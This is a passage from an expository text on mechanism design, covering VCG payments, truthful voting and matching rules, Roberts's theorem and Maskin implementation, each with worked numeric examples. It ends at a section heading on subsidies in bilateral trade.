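The same rule works for sharing out work, with costs in place of values. The coordinator picks the cheapest assignment and pays each worker the amount by which its presence lowers the others' costs. Suppose three delivery firms, or robots with different owners, can each take one of two jobs. Their private costs are:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 3 | 8 |
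| Firm B | 5 | 4 |
| Firm C | 7 | 9 |

The cheapest assignment gives job 1 to A and job 2 to B, for a total of 7. Without A, the cheapest would be C on job 1 and B on job 2, for a total of 11. A therefore receives 11 minus B's cost of 4, which is 7, and makes a profit of 4. Without B, the cheapest total would be 12, so B receives 12 minus A's cost of 3, which is 9, and makes a profit of 5. If A claimed that job 1 cost it 6, it would still receive 7. If it claimed 8, C would get the job and A would earn nothing.

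The coordinator pays 16 for work that costs 7 because A and B are much cheaper than their replacement, C. Without C, losing A or B would leave a job undone, so the coordinator would need to state in advance how much each job is worth to it. That value would cap the payments.

Firms can also lie about what they are able to do. *Of Mechanism Design and Multiagent Planning*, by van der Krogt, de Weerdt and Zhang, studies companies that each contribute actions to a joint plan. VCG payments remove the incentive to misstate costs or hide abilities, but firms can still gain by claiming abilities they lack, because the payments depend on what firms promise and not on what they do. In the example above, C could claim that it can do job 1 at a cost of 1. The coordinator would pick C and pay it 7 − 4 = 3, even if C had no van. The paper proposes that the coordinator take a deposit from every firm, as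 large as the total reward for all the goals, and keep it if the firm's part of the plan fails because of a false claim.

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) develops the payments for a large organisation whose head divides resources among divisions. A manager who overstates what their division could do with more money gets more of it. If the head paid managers only for correct decisions, the head would need to know which decisions are correct. A share of total profit gives managers the right incentive, but one manager's mistake then lowers the others' pay. Groves instead lets each division keep its own profit and adds the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make, given all the reports, minus a fixed charge. Each manager then wants the head to have accurate information, and the head doesn't need to be able to check it. These payments work like charging divisions for resources,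 except that the price can differ between divisions.

Reporting preferences over every option can be impractical. *Surrogate Optimal Control for Strategic Multi-Agent Systems* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2019) considers a building manager who controls the heating in every apartment. Residents differ in how they weigh comfort against energy use at each moment, and heat leaks between apartments. Each resident sends only a list of numbers, including weights, temperature limits and an expected temperature path. The manager puts these into a standard cost formula and charges fees, partly for any gap between the expected path and the actual one. The best heating plan is then a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than VCG's because sending an honest message is a resident's best choice only if the others do the same.

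### Why no other efficient rule works

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if players could have any values, Groves payments are the only ones that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy and always produce the welfare-maximising choice. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended the result to cases where the coordinator can rule out some values in advance. The result still holds if the possible value functions are smoothly connected, meaning that any one of them can change gradually into any other while staying within the possible set. This is true, for example, whenever a weighted average of any two possible value functions is also possible.

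Any payment rule can be written in the Groves form if hᵢ may also depend on player i's own report. The coordinator's choice maximizes total welfare when i is honest, so a very small lie barely changes the total. If hᵢ rose or fell with i's report, i could gain from a small lie that moved hᵢ in i's favor. So if honesty is each player's best choice, hᵢ can't change along any smooth path from one report to another, and the payments must be Groves payments.

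The argument fails when there are gaps between the possible values. Suppose one bidder's value is known to be either 0 or 10, and its rival's value is 4. The second-price rule charges the first bidder 4 when it wins, but the coordinator could charge 9. If its value is 10, the bidder still gains 1 by reporting truthfully, and if its value is 0, it loses 9 by claiming 10. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) works out how much a coordinator can earn from such gaps without giving up efficiency.

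A related result covers mechanisms in which truthful reporting is a player's best choice only on average. Ausubel and Milgrom show in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that every mechanism with an efficient equilibrium charges each player the same on average as VCG, provided that losers pay nothing and players' values are independent and drawn from a smoothly connected set that includes zero. In the earlier auction with two bidders and values between 0 and 1, a bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.4 when it wins. In a second-price auction, it would win just as often and pay its rival's bid, which would average 0.4 across those wins.

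### When each player's type is one number

Sometimes a single number, such as a player's value per unit or cost per hour, describes all of its private information. Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions led to a simple test for whether payments can make a rule truthful in such cases, even if the rule does not maximise welfare. Let x(v) be the amount a player gets when it reports v and the others' reports are fixed. Payments can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy exactly when x never falls as v rises. Myerson proved this for the case where truthful reporting is best on average, and the same reasoning applies to dominant strategies.

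Half of the proof takes two lines. Let p(v) be the payment and take two possible values, z < v. A player with value v must not gain by reporting z, and a player with value z must not gain by reporting v:

v·x(v) − p(v) ≥ v·x(z) − p(z), and z·x(z) − p(z) ≥ z·x(v) − p(v).

Suppose a player who reports v wins the item with probability x(v) and pays p(v), with the other players' reports fixed. If truthful reporting is always the best choice, a player with value v can't gain by reporting z, so v·x(v) − p(v) ≥ v·x(z) − p(z). Likewise, a player with value z can't gain by reporting v, so z·x(z) − p(z) ≥ z·x(v) − p(v). Adding these inequalities gives (v − z)(x(v) − x(z)) ≥ 0, so x(v) can't be less than x(z) when v > z. For example, no payments can make bidders honest if the second-highest bidder wins the item, because a bidder can then lose the item by raising their bid.

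In the other direction, if x never falls, the payment that makes truth dominant is

p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz,

assuming that a player with a value of 0 pays nothing. In words, the player pays for each extra unit at the lowest report that would have won that unit. With one item, x jumps from 0 to 1 at the highest rival bid, so the winner pays that bid. For costs, the test reverses: a worker that reports a higher cost must never get more work.

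The formula can be used to price online ads. Suppose a page has a top slot that gets 100 clicks an hour and a lower slot that gets 60. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $6 and $3. The first advertiser would get the lower slot's 60 clicks with any bid above $3, and another 40 with any bid above $6. It therefore pays 60 × 3 + 40 × 6 = $420 an hour, or $4.20 a click. The second advertiser pays 60 × 3 = $180 an hour, or $3 a click. VCG gives the same payments.

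According to *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014), Google's search-ad auction, which started in 2002, instead charged each advertiser the next bid below its own. In the example, the first advertiser would pay $6 a click and gain 100 × (10 − 6) = $400 by bidding honestly. If it bid $5, it would drop to the lower slot, pay $3 a click and gain 60 × (10 − 3) = $420, so bidding honestly is not its best choice.

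A few months after the launch, the Google engineer Eric Veach devised a truthful auction that Hal Varian recognised as VCG. Google shelved it because its engineers were busy, the rule was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their usual bids. In 2012 the company adopted a version of VCG for ads matched to the text of a web page. By then Google sometimes enlarged one good ad and dropped the others, and VCG could price that choice easily. Varian and Harris, who both worked at Google, report that the design took a lot of work but seemed to work well. Facebook was also using VCG for its ads.

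### Decisions over time

Many decisions repeat, and players learn new information between them. In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) have each player report its current information in every period. The coordinator makes the choice that is best for the present and future combined, and charges each player for the loss its presence causes the others, including lost future opportunities.

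Their example is a facility that completes one task per period. Suppose the tasks are worth 10, 6 and 4 to their owners, and each period of delay cuts a task's value by 10%. The best order is from most to least valuable. If the owner of the first task were absent, the others would get 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.60. With that owner present, they get 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.64, so the first owner pays the difference, 0.96. In an auction for a single slot, the first owner would pay 6, but here it pays much less because it only delays the others. The second owner pays 0.40 when its turn comes, and the third pays nothing.

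Honest reporting is each player's best choice here whatever the others currently know, as long as the others also report honestly. It is not a dominant strategy, because players could base their later reports on what someone said earlier. A player may also regret an honest report after learning something new. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that nobody gains by leaving early and that the coordinator never has to add money. These results assume that one player's information reveals nothing about another's, and that all players discount the future at the same rate.

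*Optimal Coordination of Loosely-Coupled Self-Interested Robots* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) applies the idea to robots that search a riverbed for gold. The robots have different owners, only one can work in a place at a time, and each knows only its own situation. If a coordinator paid each robot what all the others earned, the robots would be honest, but the total payments would be about the value of the gold multiplied by the number of robots. The coordinator therefore also charges each robot an amount, fixed at the start, based on what the others can expect to earn under the best joint plan. On average, the charges cancel out the payments. The robots stay honest because nothing they report can affect the charge. Each robot expects to gain from taking part, but an unlucky one could end up worse off. Bergemann and Välimäki's payments prevent this.

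If the coordinator must return all the money to the players, truthful reporting is each player's best choice only on average. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) constructs payments that sum to zero and still lead to efficient decisions over many periods.

### Low revenue

VCG can raise very little money. In the two-item example, players 2 and 3 pay 5 in total, although player 1 would have paid up to 10 for the same pair. If the values of players 2 and 3 for their items rose to 10 each, each would pay 10 − 10 = 0. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio licences in which one bidder offers $2 billion for the pair and two others each offer $2 billion for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay nothing. If either winner had stayed away, the seller would have received $2 billion.

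Ausubel and Milgrom consider this reason enough to reject VCG for most practical uses. They also point out that two bidders can pay different prices for identical items. Suppose one bidder offers 12 for one item and 13 for two, and another offers 12 for one and 20 for two. Each wins one item, but the first pays 8 and the second pays 1. The same weakness can let bidders gain by colluding or bidding under false names.

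The revenue problem arises because player 1 wants only the pair. It could not occur if the items were substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduced demand for another. For example, if player 1 valued each item at 5 on its own, players 2 and 3 would pay 5 each, for a total of 10. VCG is therefore much safer for selling similar items than for selling items that are worth more together.

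Another reply is that a coordinator whose goal is welfare shouldn't mind leaving money with the players. Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry proved that, if the range of possible values has no gaps, no efficient, truthful mechanism that players join willingly raises more money than VCG. A coordinator that wants more revenue therefore has to accept a worse outcome in some cases. For example, if it set a minimum price of 8 for the telescope night, Group A would pay 8 instead of 7, but the telescope would stand idle if no group valued the night at 8 or more. By Myerson's test, bidders would still be honest, because a higher bid never loses the night.

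### Welfare measured in money

VCG maximises the total amount players would pay for an outcome, which isn't the same as how much the outcome benefits them. Suppose a clinic has one open appointment. A rich patient with a minor complaint would pay $1,000 for it, and a poor patient in severe pain could pay only $200. VCG gives the appointment to the rich patient for $200. Every truthful, efficient rule has this problem, because "efficient" here means maximising the total amount players would pay.

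One solution is to weight the bids. If the clinic counts each of the poor patient's dollars as six, the poor patient's $200 bid counts as $1,200 and beats the other patient's $1,000 bid. The poor patient pays the lowest bid that would have won, which is $1,000 ÷ 6, or about $167. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy, because each patient's payment depends only on the other's bid and on the weights. However, the clinic has to know who is poor without relying on what patients say, since everyone would claim to be poor.

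Payments don't have to be in ordinary money. Groves suggests treating them as "success indicators" for managers, and Cavallo and colleagues note that any secure, transferable and fairly stable currency would do for robots. A coordinator could give everyone the same number of tokens, so that wealth no longer mattered. But players must value the tokens they keep. If tokens are worthless after the last decision, players will bid all they have left, and the coordinator can't tell from their bids how much they care about the decision.

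Limited cash can also stop truthful reporting from being a bidder's best choice. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, two licences are for sale. Bidder A values one at $1 billion and both at $2 billion, but can't bid more than $1.2 billion. Bidder B offers $0.8 billion for one. If a third bidder, C, offers nothing, A should bid $1.2 billion for the pair and less than $0.4 billion for a single licence, since otherwise the coordinator would give B one of the two. If C offers $1.1 billion for one, A should bid more than $0.8 billion for a single licence, to beat B for the other. A's best bid depends on C's offer, which A doesn't know, so A has no dominant strategy, even though it would pay no more than $0.8 billion in either case.

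## Which collective goals can be reached when players may lie?

VCG payments make honesty each player's best choice when the coordinator wants the highest total value. A coordinator may have a different goal, such as helping the worst-off player or electing a widely liked candidate. Theorists describe such a goal as a social choice rule, which specifies the right outcome for every combination of players' types. To prove that no auction, ballot, bargaining procedure or other mechanism can reach a goal, they can use the revelation principle, which lets them consider only mechanisms that ask players to report their types and make honesty the best choice.

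### The revelation principle

Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium whose outcome is f(θ) when the players' types are θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ). Then there is also a mechanism in which players report their types, and honest reporting is an equilibrium with the same outcome f(θ). This holds for both dominant-strategy and Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

To prove it, let sᵢ(θᵢ) be what player i does in the original mechanism when its type is θᵢ, and let g be the rule that turns everyone's actions into an outcome. The new coordinator asks for types, works out the action that each reported type would have taken, and applies g:

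f(θ) = g(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ)).

If player i reports a false type θᵢ′, the coordinator plays sᵢ(θᵢ′) on its behalf. Player i could have played sᵢ(θᵢ′) in the original mechanism, but sᵢ(θᵢ) was its best choice there, so it doesn't gain from the false report.

To find out whether a goal is possible, a coordinator therefore only has to check whether payments can make honest reporting a dominant strategy. For example, no payments can make honest bidding a dominant strategy when the second-highest bidder wins. So no procedure, with any number of rounds and any kind of message, gives players dominant strategies under which the person who values the item second most always gets it.

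The revelation principle does not guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes a setting in which players know everything about each other. The coordinator asks each player to describe everyone's type, and if all but one agree, it ignores the dissenter. With three or more players, honesty is an equilibrium because nobody can change the result alone. Any lie that all the players tell together is an equilibrium for the same reason.

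The revelation principle also doesn't guarantee short messages. In the earlier sale of 30 telescope nights, reporting honestly would require each group to give a value for every bundle of nights, while an auction with rising prices only requires each group to name the nights it wants at the current prices. The truthful version also requires the coordinator to calculate every player's strategy, which the players would otherwise do themselves. The principle helps find out what is possible, but the mechanism a coordinator runs may look quite different.

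### Voting without payments

Suppose five voters choose among candidates A, B and C by the Borda rule. Each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. If candidates tie, the first in the alphabet wins.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters who rank A, B, C | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Two voters who rank B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 7 |

B wins, but if one of the first three voters puts B last, B drops to 11 points and A wins the tie. If two of them do, A wins 11 to 10. Borda knew about this weakness and meant his method only for "honest men".

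Other voting rules have the same problem. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied rules for three or more candidates in which voters may rank the candidates in any strict order and every candidate wins for some set of ballots. They proved that honesty is always a dominant strategy only under a dictatorship, where one particular voter's first choice always wins. With only two candidates, majority voting makes honesty a dominant strategy.

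*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof that looks for ever smaller decisive groups, where a group is decisive if a candidate wins whenever every member ranks that candidate first. If honesty is always best, the whole electorate is decisive. When ballots that elect A are replaced one at a time with ballots that put A first, A must keep winning, since otherwise a voter who truly ranks A first would do better with the old ballot.

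The proof then shows that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. It uses two facts:

- If every voter's first choice is either A or B, one of those two wins.
- If a candidate wins when a group ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last, the group is decisive. No member can undo the win by changing to another ballot with the same first choice, since that member would then prefer the old ballot. No outsider can undo it either, since an outsider who ranks the winner last would gladly have done so already. A few more swaps of this kind extend the group's power to every other candidate.

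Suppose Mia belongs to a decisive group of two or more voters. She and everyone outside the group rank A first and B last, while the rest of the group rank B first and A last. Either A or B wins. If B wins, it does so even though everyone but the rest of the group ranks it last, so the rest of the group is decisive without Mia. If A wins, a similar chain of swaps shows that Mia is decisive alone. Repeating this step eventually leaves one decisive voter, who is the dictator.

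Choosing the winner partly by chance helps only a little. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if voting honestly is always each voter's best choice and the rule never picks a candidate whom everyone likes less than some other, the rule must be a lottery over dictators, as *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) recounts. Such a rule picks one voter at random and elects that voter's first choice. In the example above, if each voter is equally likely to be picked, A would win with probability 60% and B with 40%.

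### Preferences with one peak

The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options, but in some problems their rankings are clearly restricted. Suppose five colleagues share an office and their ideal temperatures are 17, 18, 20, 21 and 24 degrees. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each colleague likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal in either direction.

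If the coordinator sets the temperature to the average of the reports, honest reports give 20 degrees, but the colleague who wants 24 can get exactly that by reporting 44. If the coordinator uses the median, honest reports also give 20 degrees, but the same colleague could report 44 and the median would still be 20. Reporting less than 20 could only lower it. Under the median rule, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone.

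The median is one of a family of rules that make honesty a dominant strategy. Hervé Moulin showed which rules belong to this family, among those that treat players alike and never choose an outcome when all would prefer another. For n players, they are the rules that take the median of the players' ideals and n − 1 fixed numbers (Novikov 2026, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*). The coordinator chooses these numbers, called "phantom voters", in advance. With five colleagues, four phantoms at 19 degrees make 19 the default, which changes only if all five want it warmer or all want it cooler. Two phantoms at the lowest possible temperature and two at the highest give the ordinary median.

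A similar rule can share out a fixed amount of something. Suppose three groups want 2, 6 and 10 hours on a computer with 12 hours free, and each would rather not have more than it wants. Dividing the time in proportion to requests gives the middle group 4 hours, but it can get its ideal 6 by asking for 12. The uniform rule instead caps each group at 5 hours, so they get 2, 5 and 5. Asking for more doesn't raise the cap, and a group that asks for less than its share only loses time. Yves Sprumont and Stephen Ching proved in the 1990s that the uniform rule is the only one that makes honesty a dominant strategy, wastes nothing and treats equal requests equally.

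Decisions with several parts are harder. The coordinator can take a separate median for each part, but the combined result may not be feasible. Suppose three people propose splitting a budget of 10 among three projects as (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5). The median for each project is 5, so the total is 15, which exceeds the budget.

### Matching doctors to hospitals

Preferences are also restricted when each player cares only about its own share of the outcome. A new doctor looking for a hospital job cares where they will work, but usually not where strangers will. This restriction makes honest matching possible without money, at least for one side of the market.

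Suppose three doctors and three hospitals with one job each have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | X | Y | Z |
| Finn | Y | X | Z |
| Gus | X | Y | Z |
| Hospital X | Finn | Eva | Gus |
| Hospital Y | Eva | Finn | Gus |
| Hospital Z | Eva | Finn | Gus |

In David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's deferred acceptance procedure, each doctor applies to their first choice. Each hospital holds the applicant it likes best so far and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no one is rejected. Here Eva gets X and Finn gets Y, while X and then Y reject Gus, who gets Z. The result is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

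A doctor can't do better than to rank hospitals honestly. Applying to a favourite first doesn't hurt the doctor's chances at other hospitals, because a rejected doctor can still displace someone the next hospital has provisionally accepted.

When doctors apply to hospitals, the hospitals can still gain by lying. If X falsely ranks Gus above Eva, it rejects Eva, who then applies to Y and displaces Finn. Finn, X's true first choice, then applies to X. If hospitals make the offers, doctors can gain by lying instead. When everyone is honest, Eva goes to Y and Finn to X, but Eva can get X by claiming to prefer Z to Y.

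The US residency match, which places new doctors in training jobs, began in the early 1950s with a procedure in which hospitals made the offers. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2024), critics objected in the 1990s that it favoured hospitals and gave students reasons to misstate their preferences. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the match around a procedure in which doctors apply to hospitals, and their design has been used since 1998. Their simulations suggested that the change would affect few doctors and that almost nobody could gain by lying.

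The guarantee does not cover couples who want jobs near each other, because each partner then cares about the other's match. With couples, a stable result may not exist, and no procedure makes honesty a dominant strategy for every doctor. Couples make up 5–10% of residents, and in several years the redesigned match has failed to produce a stable result.

### Which goals can payments make truthful?

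Payments let the coordinator reach many more goals, but some appealing ones remain out of reach. Suppose a village with two districts, North and South, must choose between a library and a pool. The coordinator wants the option that gives the worse-off district the higher value. South values the library at 5 and the pool at 8.

| North's values | Lower value with the library | Lower value with the pool | Coordinator's choice |
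|---|---|---|---|
| Library 4, pool 2 | 4 | 2 | Library |
| Library 10, pool 6 | 5 | 6 | Pool |

Given South's report, North's payment can depend only on which option the coordinator picks. If two reports led to the same option at different prices, North would always send the cheaper one. Let d be the extra amount North pays for the library compared with the pool. In the first case, the library is worth 2 more to North than the pool, and North must be willing to have the library, so d can be at most 2. In the second case, the library is worth 4 more to North, but North must be willing to have the pool, so d must be at least 4. No value of d meets both conditions.

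The general test is cyclical monotonicity. Fix the other players' reports, and let f(v) be the outcome when a player reports the values v. Take any list of possible types v¹, v², …, vᵏ, and let the list return to v¹ at the end. The goal passes if, for every such list,

Σⱼ [vʲ(f(vʲ)) − vʲ(f(vʲ⁺¹))] ≥ 0.

Each term is what a player of one type would lose, before payments, by pretending to be the next type on the list. The sum for the two cases in the village is (4 − 2) + (6 − 10) = −2, so the goal fails.

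Every truthful goal must satisfy the condition above. If honesty is best with payments p, then vʲ(f(vʲ)) − p(vʲ) ≥ vʲ(f(vʲ⁺¹)) − p(vʲ⁺¹) for each type vʲ on the list. Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels the payments and leaves that condition.

Conversely, the coordinator can build payments for any goal that passes this test. Choose a starting type, and let the length of a step from type w to type v be v(f(v)) − v(f(w)). Set the payment p(v) to the lowest total length of any chain of steps from the starting type to v. A lowest total exists because adding a cycle to a chain never reduces its length. A chain can reach v through w, so p(v) ≤ p(w) + v(f(v)) − v(f(w)). This rearranges to v(f(v)) − p(v) ≥ v(f(w)) − p(w), so a player of type v doesn't gain by reporting w.

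Checking every possible list of types takes a lot of work. In auction-like settings where the possible values have no gaps, checking pairs of types is enough. If each type is also a single number, this becomes Myerson's test that a player who reports a higher number never receives less.

### Roberts's theorem

Cyclical monotonicity is a test for one goal at a time. Kevin Roberts found in 1979 what the goals that pass look like. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the result for a finite set of at least three outcomes, any of which the rule might choose. If a player's value for each outcome can be any number, payments can make honesty a dominant strategy only if the coordinator always picks an outcome a that maximises

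Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢ(a) − κ(a).

Here λᵢ is a fixed weight for player i, which can't be negative, and κ(a) is a fixed handicap for outcome a. At least one weight must be positive. Suppose the village now has three options, and the coordinator counts South's values double:

| | Opera house | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's value | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| South's value | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Handicap | 6 | 2 | 0 |
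| Score | 12 + 2 − 6 = 8 | 5 + 12 − 2 = 15 | 3 + 8 − 0 = 11 |

The coordinator builds the school. Payments work as in VCG, adjusted for the weights. Without South, the opera house would win with a score of 6, and the school would score only 5 − 2 = 3. South pays the 3-point difference divided by its weight, which is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.50. North doesn't change the result, so it pays nothing.

The coordinator can therefore choose only the weights and handicaps. It can favour a poor district or penalise an expensive building, but it must fix the weights in advance, so it can't favour whichever district turns out to be worse off. A dictatorship is the special case in which one player has all the weight.

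The proof uses the fact that if the coordinator picks outcome a, and then every player's value for a rises by more than their value for any other outcome, the coordinator must still pick a. Otherwise some player could gain by misreporting. Mishra and Sen use this to show that a rule that treats all outcomes alike must rank them by how much the players value them, and that only a weighted sum of those values gives a ranking with the necessary properties.

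The theorem depends on unrestricted values. In a sale of one telescope night, each group cares only whether it gets the night, and many more rules make honesty a dominant strategy. For example, the coordinator could give the night to group A whenever the square of A's value exceeds B's value, and charge the winner the lowest value that would still have won. Honesty is dominant under this rule, although the rule does not maximize a weighted sum of values. Limits on the size of values can also allow other rules. Mishra and Sen give an example with two players, three outcomes and all values between 0 and 1. They prove, however, that the theorem still holds under such limits if the rule treats all options alike.

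*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem to some players for whom the worth of money varies. The extended theorem replaces value with willingness to pay, provided that no player loses by joining and the coordinator never pays players.

### Players who know each other's types

Requiring dominant strategies is demanding. Neighbours, business partners or rival firms may know each other's preferences well even if the coordinator doesn't. The coordinator can use this knowledge by aiming for Nash equilibrium instead. The revelation principle is then little help, because a player's best message can depend on everyone's type, not just its own.

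In *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) gives an example in which an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The consumers know whether the world is in state 1 or state 2, but the authority doesn't. It wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

| | Alice's ranking, best first | Bob's ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
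| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

Asking them for the state doesn't work. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2", while Bob prefers oil to gas in both and always says "state 1". Instead, the authority lets Alice choose a row and Bob a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
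| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice then prefers oil to nuclear, so she chooses Top and they get oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does. Bob then prefers gas to nuclear, so he chooses Right and they get gas. The authority gets the right fuel in both states without learning the state first.

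Maskin showed in 1977 that a goal can be reached in this way only if it satisfies a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. If an outcome is right in one state, it must also be right in any other state where it hasn't fallen relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking.

To see why, take an equilibrium that leads to a in the first state. A player who switches strategy alone can reach only outcomes it likes no better than a. If a hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking, this remains true in the new state, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium and lead to a.

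In the energy example, oil is no longer the right choice in state 2, but it has also fallen from Alice's second choice to her last, so the condition holds. Suppose instead that the states differ only in that nuclear overtakes coal at the bottom of Alice's ranking in state 2, and that the authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2. Oil hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking, so no mechanism can achieve this goal.

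The village also cannot reach its goal of helping the worse-off district, even if the districts know each other's values. Between the two cases, the library's advantage over the pool rises from 2 to 4 for North and stays the same for South, yet the coordinator wants to switch to the pool.

Elections remain a problem under Nash equilibrium, which can implement only rules that satisfy Maskin monotonicity. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, if voters may have any strict ranking and at least three candidates can win, a rule that always names a single winner meets this condition only if it is a dictatorship. Moving to Nash equilibrium helps the coordinator more when preferences are restricted or when it accepts any of several outcomes.

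### How Maskin's mechanism works

With three or more players, a goal can be reached if it satisfies both Maskin monotonicity and a condition called no veto power. No veto power means that if all players except possibly one have the same favourite outcome, the goal includes that outcome. When players divide goods that everyone wants, this condition holds automatically, because each player would most like to get everything and so no two players have the same favourite outcome.

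The mechanism asks each player to name an outcome, a state and a whole number. It then applies three rules:

- If everyone names the same state and the outcome that is right for it, they get that outcome.
- If all but one agree in this way, the dissenter gets the outcome they ask for only if, in the state that the others named, the dissenter would like it no better than the agreed outcome. Otherwise, the agreed outcome stands.
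- In all other cases, the player with the highest number gets the outcome they named. If there is a tie, the first of the tied players on a fixed list wins.

Suppose a third consumer, Carol, joins Alice and Bob. Carol likes oil best in state 1 and gas best in state 2. If the state is 1 and all three say so, they get oil. Alice would like gas, but she can't get it, because she prefers gas to oil in the state that Bob and Carol named.

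Suppose the state is 2, but all three say it is 1. Alice can ask for nuclear, and the mechanism grants her request because she would like nuclear less than oil if the state really were 1. Nuclear is her favourite in state 2, so she asks for it and the false agreement breaks down. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls a player in Alice's position a whistle-blower. Maskin monotonicity guarantees that one exists whenever an agreed lie would lead to a wrong outcome.

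The number contest deals with disagreement, because anyone who isn't getting their favourite outcome can name a higher number and get it. Disagreement can therefore be an equilibrium only if the outcome is already the favourite of all players, or all but one. By no veto power, that outcome then meets the collective goal.

The third player lets the coordinator identify a single player whose report differs from the others'. If there are only two players, and Alice says "state 1" while Bob says "state 2", the coordinator can't tell which of them is lying. When two players may have any preferences, the only rules the coordinator can implement that always choose an outcome that can't be improved for both are dictatorships, a result that *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) traces to Maskin and to Hurwicz and Schmeidler.

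### The objection to number contests

Alice, Bob and Carol have different favourites in both states, so if they disagree, at least two of them will always want to name a higher number. There is no highest number, so the contest has no equilibrium. The proof relies on this to ensure that play never settles on a bad outcome. But real players would have to stop somewhere, and the theory can't predict where. Limiting the numbers to a short list doesn't solve the problem, since players may then choose at random and end up with a wrong outcome. Matthew Jackson made this objection in 1992. Sönmez remarks that the mechanism is plainly not meant for practical use, and Maskin and Sjostrom agree that anyone applying the theory would look for something much simpler.

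One solution is to settle for reaching the right outcome with a probability close to 1, which theorists call virtual implementation. The coordinator can use the remaining probability to learn about preferences. In the energy problem that no mechanism could solve, the states differ only in whether Alice prefers coal or nuclear. The authority could let her choose between those two and carry out her choice 1% of the time. If her choice affects nothing else, she has no reason to lie, so her choice reveals the state.

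The coordinator can then use this choice to check what players say about the main decision. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima split that decision into many small parts. Suppose it is worth at most $100 to any player, and the coordinator divides it into 1,000 parts and asks for a separate report on each. A lie about one part gains a player at most $0.10, so a $0.20 fine for whoever lies earliest in the sequence of reports outweighs the gain. Nobody wants to be the first to lie, so nobody lies, although players may need to reason through a thousand steps about each other to see this. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) uses a similar construction for three or more players who can back up their reports with evidence, and keeps the fines as small as the coordinator likes.

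*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) shows how to reach the right outcome with certainty. If the coordinator can use lotteries and payments, a mechanism with a finite number of messages and no number contest can do this if and only if the goal satisfies Maskin monotonicity. The result holds even if players choose at random. The payments can be arbitrarily small and never occur in equilibrium, and the mechanism still works if players are slightly unsure about each other's types. This answers Jackson's objection for such goals.

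Goals that violate Maskin monotonicity need other methods, and these can be fragile. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that almost any goal can be reached if players move in turn and can challenge each other's claims. But according to Novikov, Philippe Aghion and colleagues later found that when a goal violates Maskin monotonicity, even slight doubt about what the others know gives every such mechanism equilibria with wrong outcomes.

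## Can the scheme pay for itself if joining is voluntary?

VCG payments bring in money when the coordinator is selling something, as in the telescope auction. When it is buying, it can pay far more than the sellers' costs, as in the delivery example, where it paid 16 for work that cost the firms 7. A coordinator that arranges a trade between two people buys from one and sells to the other, so it breaks even only if the buyer pays at least as much as the seller receives.

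### One buyer and one seller

Suppose an item is worth s to its owner and b to a possible buyer. Each knows only their own value. The two values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is efficient when b is higher than s, and it creates a gain of b − s. This happens half the time, with an average gain of 1/3, so the first-best gain averages 1/6 overall.

Under VCG, the buyer pays the seller's value s, and the seller receives the buyer's value b. If b is 0.8 and s is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.8 and the coordinator adds the missing 0.3. The subsidy is always b − s, the full gain from the trade, and it averages 1/6.

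The coordinator could try to recover this money by charging each trader an entry fee of 1/12, or about 0.083. But a buyer who values the item at 0.2 gets it one time in five and gains 0.1 on average when they do. Their expected gain is only 0.02, so they would not join.

### Why every efficient rule needs a subsidy

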